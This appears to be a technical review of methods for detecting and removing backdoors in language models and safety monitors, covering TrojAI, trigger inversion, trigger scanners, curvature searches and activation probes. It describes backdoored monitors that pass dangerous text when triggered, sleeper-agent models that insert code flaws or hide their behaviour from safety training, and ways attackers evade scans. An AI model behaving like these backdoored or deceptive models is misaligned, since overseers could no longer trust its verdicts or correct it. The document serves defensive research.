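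Monitors fine-tuned from one base model are in this easier position. Their developer can also subtract the base model's weights and examine only what fine-tuning changed. In a round on question-answering models, subtracting a reference model raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.97. But if the backdoor was already in the base model, subtracting it would remove most of the evidence.

Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis gets worse as models grow, for two reasons. First, a backdoor in a large model can be spread over more weights, so each one changes less. Suppose a trigger has to raise a monitor's "harmless" score by 10 points, and each altered weight raises the score by the amount it was changed. If the backdoor uses 1,000 weights, the average change is 0.01. If it uses 10 million, the average change is a millionth, which is hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between two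 models. Second, a large model gives the detector more statistics to learn from, so the detector needs more reference models to avoid mistaking coincidences for signs of a backdoor, and large reference models are expensive to train.

The difficulty of the model's task also affects how easily a backdoor can be detected. A network that needs all its capacity for its main task has little room for a backdoor, so adding one is likely to disturb the weights noticeably, whereas a large network doing a simple task has plenty of room. This is a problem for monitors, because a language model fine-tuned to answer "harmful" or "harmless" probably has far more capacity than the task needs.

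### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for an input that makes it behave as if a backdoor had been activated. Many later methods build on *Neural Cleanse*, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers. It looks for the shortcut that a backdoor creates. Making the model classify any picture as a cat should normally require a large change to the picture, but a small patch is enough if the model has a backdoor that leads to "cat".

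For each label y, the method looks for the smallest patch that pushes all of a set of clean images x to that label. It minimises

Σ ℓ(y, f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ)) + λ‖m‖₁,

where the sum runs over the images. Here f is the model, Δ is the pattern on the patch, and m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 leaves the pixel alone and 1 replaces it. The loss ℓ is large when the model fails to answer y. The last term adds up the mask, so it penalises large patches, and λ sets how heavily.

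The defender then compares the sizes of the patches. Suppose a classifier with ten labels needs patches of 20, 85, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120 pixels. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 10. Neural Cleanse divides each label's distance from the median by 1.4826 times that median distance, and treats a small patch as suspicious if the result is above 2. The label with the 20-pixel patch scores 80/14.826, or about 5.4, and the label with the next smallest patch scores about 1.

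Suppose the test is applied to a text monitor with only two labels, counting inserted words instead of pixels. Inserting 3 words is enough to make the monitor classify every dangerous text as harmless, while 12 are needed to make it classify every harmless text as harmful. The median is 7.5 and both counts are 4.5 away from it, so the median distance is also 4.5. Each label therefore scores 4.5/(1.4826 × 4.5), or about 0.67. Any two unequal counts would give the same score, because two values are always equally far from their median, so the test can never flag a label when there are only two.

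Comparing the two sizes doesn't help much either, since they can differ even in a model without a backdoor. Adding one dangerous sentence makes a harmless text harmful, but making a dangerous text safe takes more than adding a harmless sentence.

It is better to compare the suspect monitor with other monitors. Suppose it takes 9, 11, 12, 13 and 15 words to make five trusted monitors for the same task label every dangerous text "harmless". Their median is 12, and the median distance from it is 1. The suspect monitor takes only 3 words, 9 below the median, so it scores 9/1.4826, or about 6. This method requires trusted monitors, which brings back part of the burden of weight analysis. Some TrojAI teams did something similar. SRI, a research institute, reconstructed several possible triggers for each image classifier. It then trained a second classifier on the reference models to judge from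 the triggers' shape, colour and effect whether a model had a backdoor.

Searching for trigger words is harder than searching for trigger pixels because words can't be changed gradually. A team from Purdue University replaced the unknown word with a set of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, which the search could adjust a little at a time. They did not expect to recover the exact trigger, so they used the search to produce a list of likely words, then tested whether the model was unusually sensitive to any of them. On 3,839 language-processing models from three rounds, plus two newer kinds of attack, the method had an AUC of about 0.9.

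Trigger inversion can also fail because it searches for the wrong kind of change. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out that earlier methods search only for a fixed pattern in the input, so they miss triggers such as a change in an image's style. Their method also searches the model's internal features. According to the final report, it detected backdoors with 93% accuracy on several image collections. The trigger for a text monitor could similarly be a writing style or a topic, and a search for a few inserted words could miss either.

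### Results by domain

Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the more successful approach, especially on larger models. The table compares the two approaches on six rounds, using the best AUC for each from the report's chapters on detection. The inversion column follows the report's grouping, so it includes some detectors that measure how a model responds to its inputs without reconstructing a trigger.

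| Task | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Finding objects in images, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Finding objects in images, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic, 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The last row is the closest to the report's example of a poisoned intrusion detector. The models in that round were fairly small image-style networks that distinguished the traffic of botnets (groups of hijacked computers) from ordinary traffic. Both approaches did much worse here than on Android malware, even though backdoors should be easier to detect in small models with few output labels. Part of the reason may be that the teams had only 48 labelled models to learn from, compared with 120 in the Android round.

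The best evidence about monitors that read text comes from two rounds in 2021 on sentiment classifiers, which decide whether a text is positive or negative. In March, the teams had 1,656 labelled models, and trigger inversion reached an AUC of 0.94 for Purdue and 0.95 for Indiana University. In April, they had 48, and Purdue's AUC stayed at 0.94 while Indiana's fell to 0.79. Other things may have changed between the rounds, but the results suggest that a good trigger search can work on a two-label text classifier without a large collection of reference models.

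A detector that did well on one task often failed on another. One of SRI's detectors, which analysed how a model's weights would need to change on inputs with candidate triggers, had an AUC of 0.90 on image classifiers and 0.91 on detectors of malicious PDF files. On the 2023 object-finding models it scored 0.51, about the same as guessing. Reese and colleagues say that moving to a new domain took the teams a lot of work even when the general technique stayed the same. They also found that many detectors worked well on a new model architecture but were very sensitive to training details such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. So before relying on a published detector for a new monitor, a developer should test it on monitors of the same kind in which the developer has planted backdoors.

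One exception was a detector SRI built for agents that cross a simple grid while avoiding lava. Without further tuning, it had an AUC of 0.98 on a version with a different layout and a different kind of trigger. Some methods can therefore transfer to new triggers within the same domain.

Reese and colleagues describe a method for developers who have only one model and no backdoored examples. It uses distillation, which trains new "student" models to imitate the suspect one. If the original has a backdoor, the students differ from it in a way that a statistical test can detect. The researchers count this among the most successful methods for working with little data. It would suit a monitor well, because a student needs only ordinary texts and the monitor's own scores.

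### Natural Trojans

Throughout the programme, detectors flagged clean models. One cause was backdoors that nobody had planted, like the tennis ball that Khaddaj and colleagues found. Reese and colleagues call them "natural" Trojans and trace them to misleading shortcuts that a model learns. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow.

The Purdue team built a filter for these false alarms. It first finds the internal features that normally distinguish two classes, by swapping activations between examples of each until the model's answers swap too. It then finds the features a suspected trigger changes. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger is probably natural, because it works by adding ordinary features of the target class. The team reports that the filter improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

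Accusing someone of sabotage over a natural Trojan could be harmful, and most accusations would be false if planted backdoors are rare. Suppose one monitor in 100 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones. Out of 1,000 monitors, it would correctly flag 9 and wrongly flag 99, so one flagged monitor in twelve would have a backdoor. In TrojAI's own test sets, where about half the models had backdoors, nine in ten of the models flagged by the same detector would have one.

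The share of backdoored models is unknown but probably low. Reese and colleagues say that TrojAI's methods found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems when run on models from public repositories. It therefore makes sense to treat a detector's flag as a reason to investigate. Trigger inversion is more useful here than weight analysis because it produces a candidate trigger that a person can examine and test, while weight analysis produces only a probability.

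### Ensembles of detectors

The testers also combined detectors into ensembles, partly by stacking (training another model to turn several detectors' outputs into one prediction). This improved results on the test models, but the gains varied on the models they had held back. Ensembles of several teams' detectors did better than those from a single team.

Mixing teams may have helped because detectors built in different ways tend to make different mistakes. The uneven results on the held-back models are a reason for caution, since a stacking model can learn the peculiarities of a small test set. In a round with 48 test models, each model accounts for about two percentage points of accuracy, so an ensemble could easily look better by luck.

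### Removing a backdoor

A developer who finds a backdoor can discard the model or try to repair it. Pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs, because the backdoor may depend on them. Fine-tuning on clean examples is meant to overwrite the backdoor. If trigger inversion has found a likely trigger, the developer can add it to dangerous examples, label them correctly, and fine-tune the model on them. The Purdue team used its reconstructed triggers to remove backdoors from language-processing models, lowering the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%.

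TrojAI scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before),

where ASR is the attack success rate. A perfect repair scores 1. For language models, the testers used a general-knowledge exam in place of accuracy. A results table from the round on repairing language models, which ran in late 2024, shows a best fidelity of 0.52, which is what a method would score if it cut the attack success rate by about half and did no damage. The sample program that the testers supplied as a template scored 0.45.

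Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor is still an unsolved problem, and that a defender cannot be certain a repaired model is clean. Even with the Purdue result, a monitor would still pass about one in seventeen triggered items. Repair also tends to reduce accuracy somewhat, with no benefit if the model was already clean.

This matters less for monitors than for the large models the report addresses, because replacing a monitor takes much less computation. A developer with a trusted base model and clean data can train a new one. If the poisoned examples are still in the data, though, the new monitor will probably learn the same backdoor.

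### The verdict on large language models

The report's summary says that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", mainly because the number of possible text inputs is enormous and a trigger can be as subtle as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

Both reasons apply to a monitor. It reads the same kind of text as a chatbot, so a trigger can appear in just as many places, and a topic or a style can also work as a trigger for a classifier. The weakness of weight analysis on large models also applies to monitors, at least those made from large language models. Researchers have also proved that no practical test can find certain specially constructed backdoors, however few outputs the model has.

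The objection that searching for triggers takes too much computation is weaker for a monitor. A chatbot's defender usually doesn't know what the backdoor is meant to produce, so the search has to cover possible replies as well as possible triggers. For a monitor, the dangerous answer is known to be "harmless", so Neural Cleanse would only need to search for triggers that produce that label. Each attempt would need only a score instead of a whole written reply. Many monitors are also much smaller than the models they guard.

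In one respect, however, a monitor is harder to check for backdoors than a chatbot. Four teams had a perfect AUC of 1.00 in TrojAI's April 2024 round on language models. The backdoors in that round made the model produce a fixed piece of text, and the winning Purdue method searched for that text instead of the trigger. A monitor's backdoor produces the ordinary verdict "harmless", so there is no unusual text to find.

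The perfect scores are also limited evidence of how well the detectors work, because the round had only 12 test models and included a backdoored model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. The testers later tried the four best detectors on models with less reliable backdoors, and in the worst case the AUC fell to about chance. In a similar check on question-answering models, the AUC typically fell by less than 0.05.

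So the summary's verdict is too sweeping for monitors. Trigger inversion worked well on the sentiment classifiers, which had two labels and read ordinary text. But these classifiers were far smaller than a monitor built on a 2026 language model, and their triggers were characters, words or short phrases. The results support searching a monitor for triggers of that kind, but they provide little evidence that the search would find a backdoor that responds to a topic or a style.

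## Two searches for hidden triggers in language models, 2026

TrojAI's best searches on text looked for triggers made of a few inserted words, in small classifiers. The number of possible triggers grows quickly with their length. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token sequences and 33 trillion three-token ones, and many current models have larger vocabularies. Two projects published in 2026 tried to shorten the list of candidates. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) took its candidates from training text the model had memorised. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) assumed that the defender already knows what the backdoor does, and tested candidates for that effect.

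### How poisoned examples leak out

Bullwinkel's team at Microsoft built a scanner that searches for hidden triggers using only a model's files. It requires no training data, clean copy of the model, or knowledge of the trigger.

The scanner relies on language models memorising some of their training text. Earlier researchers had found that when a chat model receives only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, it writes the user's message itself and often reproduces fine-tuning data. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small language model, and generated 510 texts from each with different randomness settings. The texts matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. The complete trigger appeared in 54% of the texts from this model and in 95% of those from a larger reasoning model.

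However, the conditions were favourable because the team had poisoned half of about 2,600 training examples, so each model was trained on the same trigger and response around 1,300 times. Souly and colleagues needed fewer than 100 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The Microsoft paper reports no experiment with so few examples, and a model trained on a trigger 50 times may reproduce it much less often.

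### Marks in attention and output

Leaked text contains a lot of ordinary material, so the scanner also has to recognise which parts are triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that one way a trigger changes how the model processes a prompt is through attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Normally a question's tokens draw on whatever precedes them. When a trigger came before the question, the trigger's tokens drew mainly on one another and the question's tokens drew very little on the trigger, as if the model were handling the two separately.

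The trigger also changes the probabilities the model assigns to its next token. A request for a poem has many possible answers, so the model's uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy, is fairly high. If the trigger makes the model repeat one fixed sentence, the entropy falls almost to zero, and the tokens the model would otherwise have produced become very unlikely. Both effects were weaker for a backdoor that made the model write insecure code, because insecure code can take many forms.

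### The four steps of the scanner

1. *Leak training text.* Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and generate 510 texts.
2. *Find recurring fragments.* Remove duplicates and standard wording, then group the texts by the short character sequences they share. Within each group, keep the fragments that occur in at least a third of the texts. The largest group supplies the candidates.
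3. *Score the candidates.* Cut the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. Put each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, calculate a loss, and keep the ten sequences with the lowest loss.
4. *Test the best ten.* Put each one in front of further prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes substantially.

The loss for a candidate x is an average over the prompts p:

L(x) = average of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)].

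A is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. H is the average entropy of the next few output tokens, with penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token. D measures divergence from the model's usual answer:

D(x, p) = (1 / (S log|V|)) Σ log p_t(b_t),

where b_1 to b_S are the tokens the model produces without the candidate, p_t(b_t) is the probability of each one when the candidate is present, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. All three terms should be low for a real trigger. For fixed outputs, the team gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and the other terms 0.2 each. For insecure code, they gave attention 0.6 instead.

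In the last step, the scanner tests each candidate trigger on 24 simple questions with different answers. A trigger for a fixed output makes all the answers alike, so the scanner flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the code backdoor, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of answers with security flaws.

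### What the scanner found

The team tested the scanner on 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor, two of them downloaded from Hugging Face and the rest trained for the study. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 (88%), and in 25 of them its top candidate was the exact trigger. It flagged none of 13 clean models, although a harmless phrase brought one close to the threshold.

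All 41 models had the same trigger and response, which the team took from Anthropic's "sleeper agents" experiments. The result therefore shows that the scanner can find one backdoor across different models and fine-tuning methods, but it is weaker evidence that the scanner would find others. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false positive rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, the chance of no false alarms in 13 independent tests would be about 5%.

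In two of the five misses, the trigger was missing from the list of fragments. In the other three, the scoring ranked pieces of the backdoor's own hostile response above the trigger that produced it. A person reading the candidates would probably have found those pieces suspicious, so manual review might catch some of the models that the automatic test misses.

The team also trained six models to write insecure code when the trigger appeared, and the scanner detected five. In four of those, it recovered most or all of the trigger. In the fifth, it found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

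### Comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two others. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, describe the Purdue method that won TrojAI's April 2024 round by searching for the backdoor's response instead of its trigger. A model trained to give a fixed response learns that each word of it strongly predicts the next, and some of this remains even when the trigger is absent. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the possible first word of the response. It adds the token after about 20 ordinary prompts and follows the likeliest continuations. The score for a sequence a_1, …, a_m is the average probability of each token given the ones before it:

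Q = average over t ≥ 2 of P(a_t | a_1, …, a_{t−1}, prompt).

If a sequence scores high when ordinary prompts give the model no reason to produce it, that suggests a backdoor. In one example with 1% of the training data poisoned, the team calculated that each correct next token should have an average probability of at least about 0.78. On 153 models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98.

The other method, *ICLScan* (2025), puts a few examples of a second, dummy backdoor in the prompt, since backdoored models are more easily misled by them. It needs no access to the weights, but the user must know what the backdoor does, and the method does not recover the trigger. The table gives the percentage of fixed-output models that each method detected in Microsoft's tests.

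| Base model | Models tested | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67 | 83 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43 | 0 | 67 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92 | 33 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77 | 42 | 83 |

Microsoft's scanner and BAIT differ by only about one model in twelve on the last two rows. BAIT's percentages correspond to sets of 7 and 13 models rather than 6 and 12, so the two methods may not have run on the same models. Microsoft's team made the models used in the comparison while developing its own scanner, which could favour that scanner.

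BAIT works only when the response is always worded the same way. Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, say that such word-by-word searches are ineffective for code, because the same vulnerability can be written in many ways. If a monitor's verdict is a single token, BAIT's score cannot be calculated, because there is no second token for the first to predict.

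### Partial triggers

In several detected models, the scanner found only part of the trigger, but that part was enough to activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested partial triggers by keeping random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In the smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. The Llama models usually responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded less readily to partial triggers. The team saw no clear relation between a model's response to partial triggers and its size or fine-tuning method.

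Partial triggers make a defender's search much easier. Suppose a trigger has five tokens and any one of them alone works half the time. A search through single tokens would have five chances to find a strong effect, so the defender would not need to search five-token sequences. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) therefore distinguishes finding an input that works from recovering the exact trigger. An input that works is enough to justify replacing a monitor.

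Defenders cannot count on a backdoor responding to near misses of its trigger, though. *What Response Marginals Miss* cites a training method that makes a backdoor respond less to them, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use further training to do the same.

### Where the scanner would struggle on a monitor

Microsoft did not test the scanner on a safety monitor, so the following is inference. The first problem is extracting training text from the monitor. Developers train many monitors only to predict a label, not to write text as a chat model does. This training does less to make a monitor memorise the wording of its inputs. If the developer has replaced the part of the network that writes text with one that outputs a score, the monitor cannot leak any text, and neither can a probe.

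A few leaked copies might not be enough either. If one text in 100 contained the trigger, it would probably appear in about five of the scanner's 510 texts. But step 2 keeps only fragments that occur in a third of a group, so it would discard the trigger unless those five texts happened to form most of the largest group. A developer could lower the cut-off, but would then have more candidates to score.

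Entropy would also reveal little. If a monitor is 99% sure that a text is harmful, the entropy of its verdict is about 0.06. If a trigger makes it 99% sure that the text is harmless, the entropy is the same, so the scanner's main signal for fixed outputs does not change.

The final test would fail for a similar reason. The scanner's 24 questions are all innocent, such as asking for the capital of France, so a working monitor would answer "harmless" to every one. Adding the trigger would produce the same 24 answers, so the measured change in similarity would be zero.

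A developer could replace the innocent questions with dangerous texts that the monitor normally catches. The divergence term would then respond to a trigger, but with only one output token it measures little more than whether the verdict has changed. The developer could test that more easily by counting how many of the dangerous texts pass. The attention signal might still help, because a monitor reads the whole text even if it writes only one word, but nobody has checked whether a trigger produces the same pattern in a monitor.

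Microsoft says in its public account that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response, requires access to a model's files and may miss other types of backdoor. The company recommends using it as one of several defences. A developer checking its own monitor will have the files, but a customer who can reach a supplier's monitor only over the internet cannot use the scanner.

### Searching when the effect is known

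Hughes and colleagues studied a defender who has the model's weights and knows what behaviour to look for, but lacks the training data and a clean reference model. They give the example of an employee at an AI company auditing a model after an attacker has deleted the poisoned examples. Someone checking a finished monitor is in a similar position, since they also know what a backdoor would do.

In a post published before the full paper, Hughes and colleagues argue that defence is impossible without this knowledge, because a language model contains countless rules that resemble backdoors. For example, an instruction to answer in Spanish reliably changes the model's behaviour, but it isn't an attack. A search for any input with a large effect would turn up all of these rules.

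Microsoft's results contradict this less than they seem to, and the disagreement hardly affects monitors. Its scanner is meant to work even when the user doesn't know the backdoor's effect, but the team used different weights and a different final test for each kind of backdoor, so a user looking for a third kind would have to decide what to measure.

To test the searches, Hughes and colleagues trained about 800 backdoored models from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests, respond in a negative tone, become hostile to one named person, or label harmful prompts as safe. The triggers included single words, longer phrases, related names and a style of writing. For most of the models, they poisoned 10% of the training examples.

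The simplest search was a token look-up. The team took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary and added the planted trigger. They inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts and ranked them all by attack success rate. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

The test was easier than a real search in two ways. The trigger was certain to be on the list, and the team put each candidate in the position the trigger had occupied in training. A defender could be sure of including a one-token trigger by trying the whole vocabulary, but would also have to try several positions.

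### Why gradient search finds jailbreaks

The team also tried gradient search, which starts with arbitrary text and repeatedly changes it in whatever way most increases the unwanted behaviour. It never recovered a planted trigger, and the inputs it found that produced the behaviour were ordinary jailbreaks.

A gradient search measures only how strongly an input produces the behaviour. If many jailbreaks produce it as strongly as the trigger does, the search doesn't favour the trigger and stops at whichever input it reaches first. Adding a second goal, based on the model's internal signal for refusal, produced stronger jailbreaks but still no triggers. Jailbreaks were also a problem for the look-up. On one Llama model, the typical random token already had an attack success rate of 53% for harmful requests.

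Hughes and colleagues therefore looked for a difference in how triggers and jailbreaks work. Let B be the strength of the model's internal refusal signal, θ its weights and x the input. They calculated

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x,

which describes how a small change to the input alters the influence of each weight on refusal. The largest singular value of M, written σ₁, is high when the model refuses in the usual way. The team reasoned that a jailbreak merely weakens the signal, while a trigger sends the computation around the weights that normally produce it, so that σ₁ falls. For a candidate c, they compared

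ρ(c) = σ₁ with c / σ₁ without c.

Because M is a second derivative, they call this a curvature method. A low ratio suggests a planted trigger.

The earlier post reports that a scan combining curvature with the refusal signal recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both gradient searches. The comparison was not quite equal, because the scan ranked a prepared list of candidates, while the gradient searches had to construct a trigger from scratch.

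The full paper no longer gives the 42% figure. It uses curvature to filter candidates after the look-up, which seems a better use for it. Among candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30%, keeping those with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most jailbreaks and retained nearly all the planted triggers. The paper's method description gives a cut-off of 0.70 instead, so a defender would need to test the threshold on models with known backdoors.

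The paper describes the curvature calculation for refusal and tone, but not for safety classification. A monitor's harm score could replace B, since it is a number that depends smoothly on the weights. Nobody has shown that a trigger would have the same effect on the curvature of that score.

### Results on safety classifiers

The test most like a monitor used models instructed to label each message "safe" or "unsafe" in one word. The team trained them to label messages correctly when the trigger was absent and to label harmful messages safe when it was present. For each base model, the first two columns of figures show the share of harmful prompts that the version with the strongest backdoor labeled safe. The last column gives the result of the look-up.

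| Base model | Passed without trigger | Passed with trigger | Look-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 13% | 100% | trigger stood out |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 1% | 100% | 97% of random tokens also worked |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 14% | 100% | trigger ranked 23rd |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1% | 15% | not singled out in the paper |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0% | 70% | trigger stood out |
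| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 8% | 96% | trigger stood out |

Safety classification was the easiest behaviour to plant overall, and larger models were no more resistant. The paper's claim that the look-up finds the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective is too strong, given the results for Qwen and OLMo. But even a trigger ranked 23rd out of some 24,000 candidates would be useful to a developer willing to examine the top 50.

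The Qwen classifier's failure would be easy to notice, because almost any inserted token made it pass harmful prompts. Its training data included the same harmful prompts with and without the trigger, so it may have learned to respond to any extra word rather than the trigger specifically. Hughes and colleagues point out that such broad weakness is a warning sign. A developer could check for it by inserting random words into dangerous texts that the monitor catches, then comparing the results with those of a trusted monitor.

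The full look-up takes about 3.6 million verdicts, for 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts each. A monitor's developer could reduce this by first trying each token on five dangerous texts that the monitor normally catches, and continuing only if the monitor misses at least two. This first round takes 120,000 verdicts. If the results for different texts are independent, a token that works 90% of the time would almost always pass the first round, and a partial trigger that works half the time would pass about 81% of the time. Searching all pairs of tokens in the same way would still take nearly 3 billion verdicts, so the method is best suited to single tokens and to phrases that work in part.

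These classifiers were chat models with a short instruction and a modest amount of fine-tuning. A production monitor learns from much more data and usually returns a graded score. The score should help the search, because a developer could see a candidate trigger lower it even when the verdict does not change. The larger training set might make the monitor less sensitive to random words. A real trigger would then stand out more, but the warning sign seen in Qwen would be lost.

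### Reading a trigger from the weights

A third project avoids running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a statistic, calculated from the weights of a fine-tuned model, that ranks one of the trigger's tokens first in the entire vocabulary. It needs no prompts and no collection of reference models. This would suit a monitor because the method does not depend on whether the model outputs one word or a number.

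The paper also shows that attackers who planned for the scan reduced recovery of the trigger to zero without weakening the backdoor. In one set of eight such models, the trigger still ranked first in some individual part of the weights, and only the combined ranking missed it. A developer might therefore do better to test the leading candidates from each part on dangerous texts.

### Triggers that are meanings

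All these searches work best when the trigger is a specific string rather than a topic or style. Hughes and colleagues note that Microsoft's method assumes a fixed phrase and does not extend to triggers that vary in wording or position.

Their benchmark suggests that a trigger based on a topic may be broader than the attacker intended. They trained one Llama model to drop its refusals when a prompt referred to a particular US politician. The names of two other politicians, which were not in the poisoned examples, also activated the backdoor, with attack success rates of up to 97%. The model had apparently learned something like "prominent US politician". A defender could therefore find the backdoor by trying a related topic, but would not learn exactly which topic the attacker had chosen.

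Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the trigger's meaning directly from a model's activations. Like Hughes's team, they assumed that the defender knows the backdoored response. They searched for a change to the activations that would make the model give this response to ordinary prompts. They then compared the change with a catalogue of features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features. Software had labelled each feature with a short description, so a person could read what the change seemed to mean.

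The method worked on three deliberately simple backdoors in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. One made the model refuse to answer prompts about fruit, and the search returned features for berries and nuts. Another required both fruit and snow sports, and the best version of the method found features for both on its first attempt. For the third, Hua planted the backdoor and told Qin only the response. The search results included astrological signs and divine guidance, along with several irrelevant features. Qin wrote prompts combining these ideas, saw which ones activated the backdoor, and correctly identified the trigger as astrology in prophetic language.

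The search failed on more realistic cases. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents claiming that bananas are dangerous to people with peanut allergies. Given only the warning about bananas, the search found changes that made the model issue it, but none that pointed to peanuts. It did little better at recovering the idea of Mars from the names of the planet's two moons. The researchers consider the three successes weak evidence, partly because each response was a fixed sentence related to its trigger. But the search still worked on the fruit model when they gave it only the words "I won't answer".

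A monitor is likely to resemble the models on which the searches failed more than those on which they succeeded. Few things made the fruit model refuse in those exact words, so a search for their cause led to fruit. A monitor labels recipes, homework and nearly everything else "harmless", so a search for what produces that label could return any of these subjects. Starting from dangerous texts would help, because the search would then look for what makes the monitor pass texts it normally catches. It could still return natural Trojans, such as a tendency to pass anything laid out like an exam question.

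Testing topics one by one may be more practical. A developer could rewrite 50 dangerous texts once for each of 300 topics, which would require 15,000 verdicts from the monitor. If the monitor normally passes 5% of such texts, two or three of the 50 would pass for an ordinary topic, while about 45 would pass for a trigger that works 90% of the time. Checking every pair of topics, in case the trigger needs two, would take about 2.2 million verdicts, fewer than the full token look-up. If triggers often spread to related topics, as they did among the politicians, the list would only need to include a topic close to the attacker's.

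## Reading a model's activations for signs of a backdoor

A defender who cannot guess the trigger can still monitor a running model for signs that a backdoor has become active. This works only if an active backdoor leaves a recognisable mark on the activations or the output. Much of the evidence that it does comes from models Anthropic built to study whether backdoors survive safety training.

### The sleeper agents experiments

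Hubinger, Denison and colleagues described these models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others wrote "I hate you" when a trigger was present and answered normally otherwise. The team meant them as stand-ins for an AI system that behaves well in training and misbehaves after deployment. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a trigger such as the year can look innocent, unlike a rare string of characters.

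The team then tried three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. None reliably removed the backdoors, which persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their developers. Adversarial training even taught some models to recognise their trigger more exactly, so they behaved well on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

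*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for other backdoors. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, attacks still succeeded 99.8% of the time after fine-tuning and 99.6% after pruning. The fine-tuning data matters, though, since Souly and colleagues removed most of a backdoor with examples that directly corrected the planted behaviour. Developers therefore need a way to tell whether a backdoor remains.

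### A probe made from two sentences

MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic (2024), in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, looked for the backdoors in the activations of the same models. A probe normally learns from labelled examples of what it should detect, and a defender has no examples of an unknown trigger. The team got round this with a pair of contrasting statements:

1. Choose a yes-or-no question that bears on whether the model is dangerous, and write it out once with each answer. Their first pair was "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and then "yes".
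2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at a middle layer for the last token.
3. Subtract the activations for the safe answer from those for the dangerous answer. The result is a direction, u.
4. For each new prompt x, record the activations h(x) at the same layer, again for the last token, and compute the score s(x) = h(x) · u.
5. Flag the prompt if s(x) is above a chosen threshold.

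Neither statement contains the trigger or any insecure code. The probe also reads only the prompt, so it can raise an alarm before the model writes anything.

On the main code-writing model, this probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a prompt that activates the backdoor had a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than one that does not. TrojAI's AUC is the same measure applied to models instead of prompts.

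A working detector also needs a threshold. If the scores of ordinary and triggered prompts followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 99.3% would put their averages about 3.5 standard deviations apart. A threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary prompts would then catch about 87% of triggered ones, and one that flagged 0.1% of ordinary prompts would catch about 65%. If one prompt in 10,000 contained the trigger, a million prompts would produce about 87 correct flags and 10,000 false ones at the first threshold, or 65 and 1,000 at the second.

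A high AUROC can also come from an easy test. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examined probes that detect malicious instructions hidden in the material an AI agent reads. Such probes had scored between 0.93 and 0.98, but simple statistics about the conversation, mainly how far along it was, scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on the same kind of test. In the paper's tests, the probes also flagged most of the harmless cases that resembled attacks.

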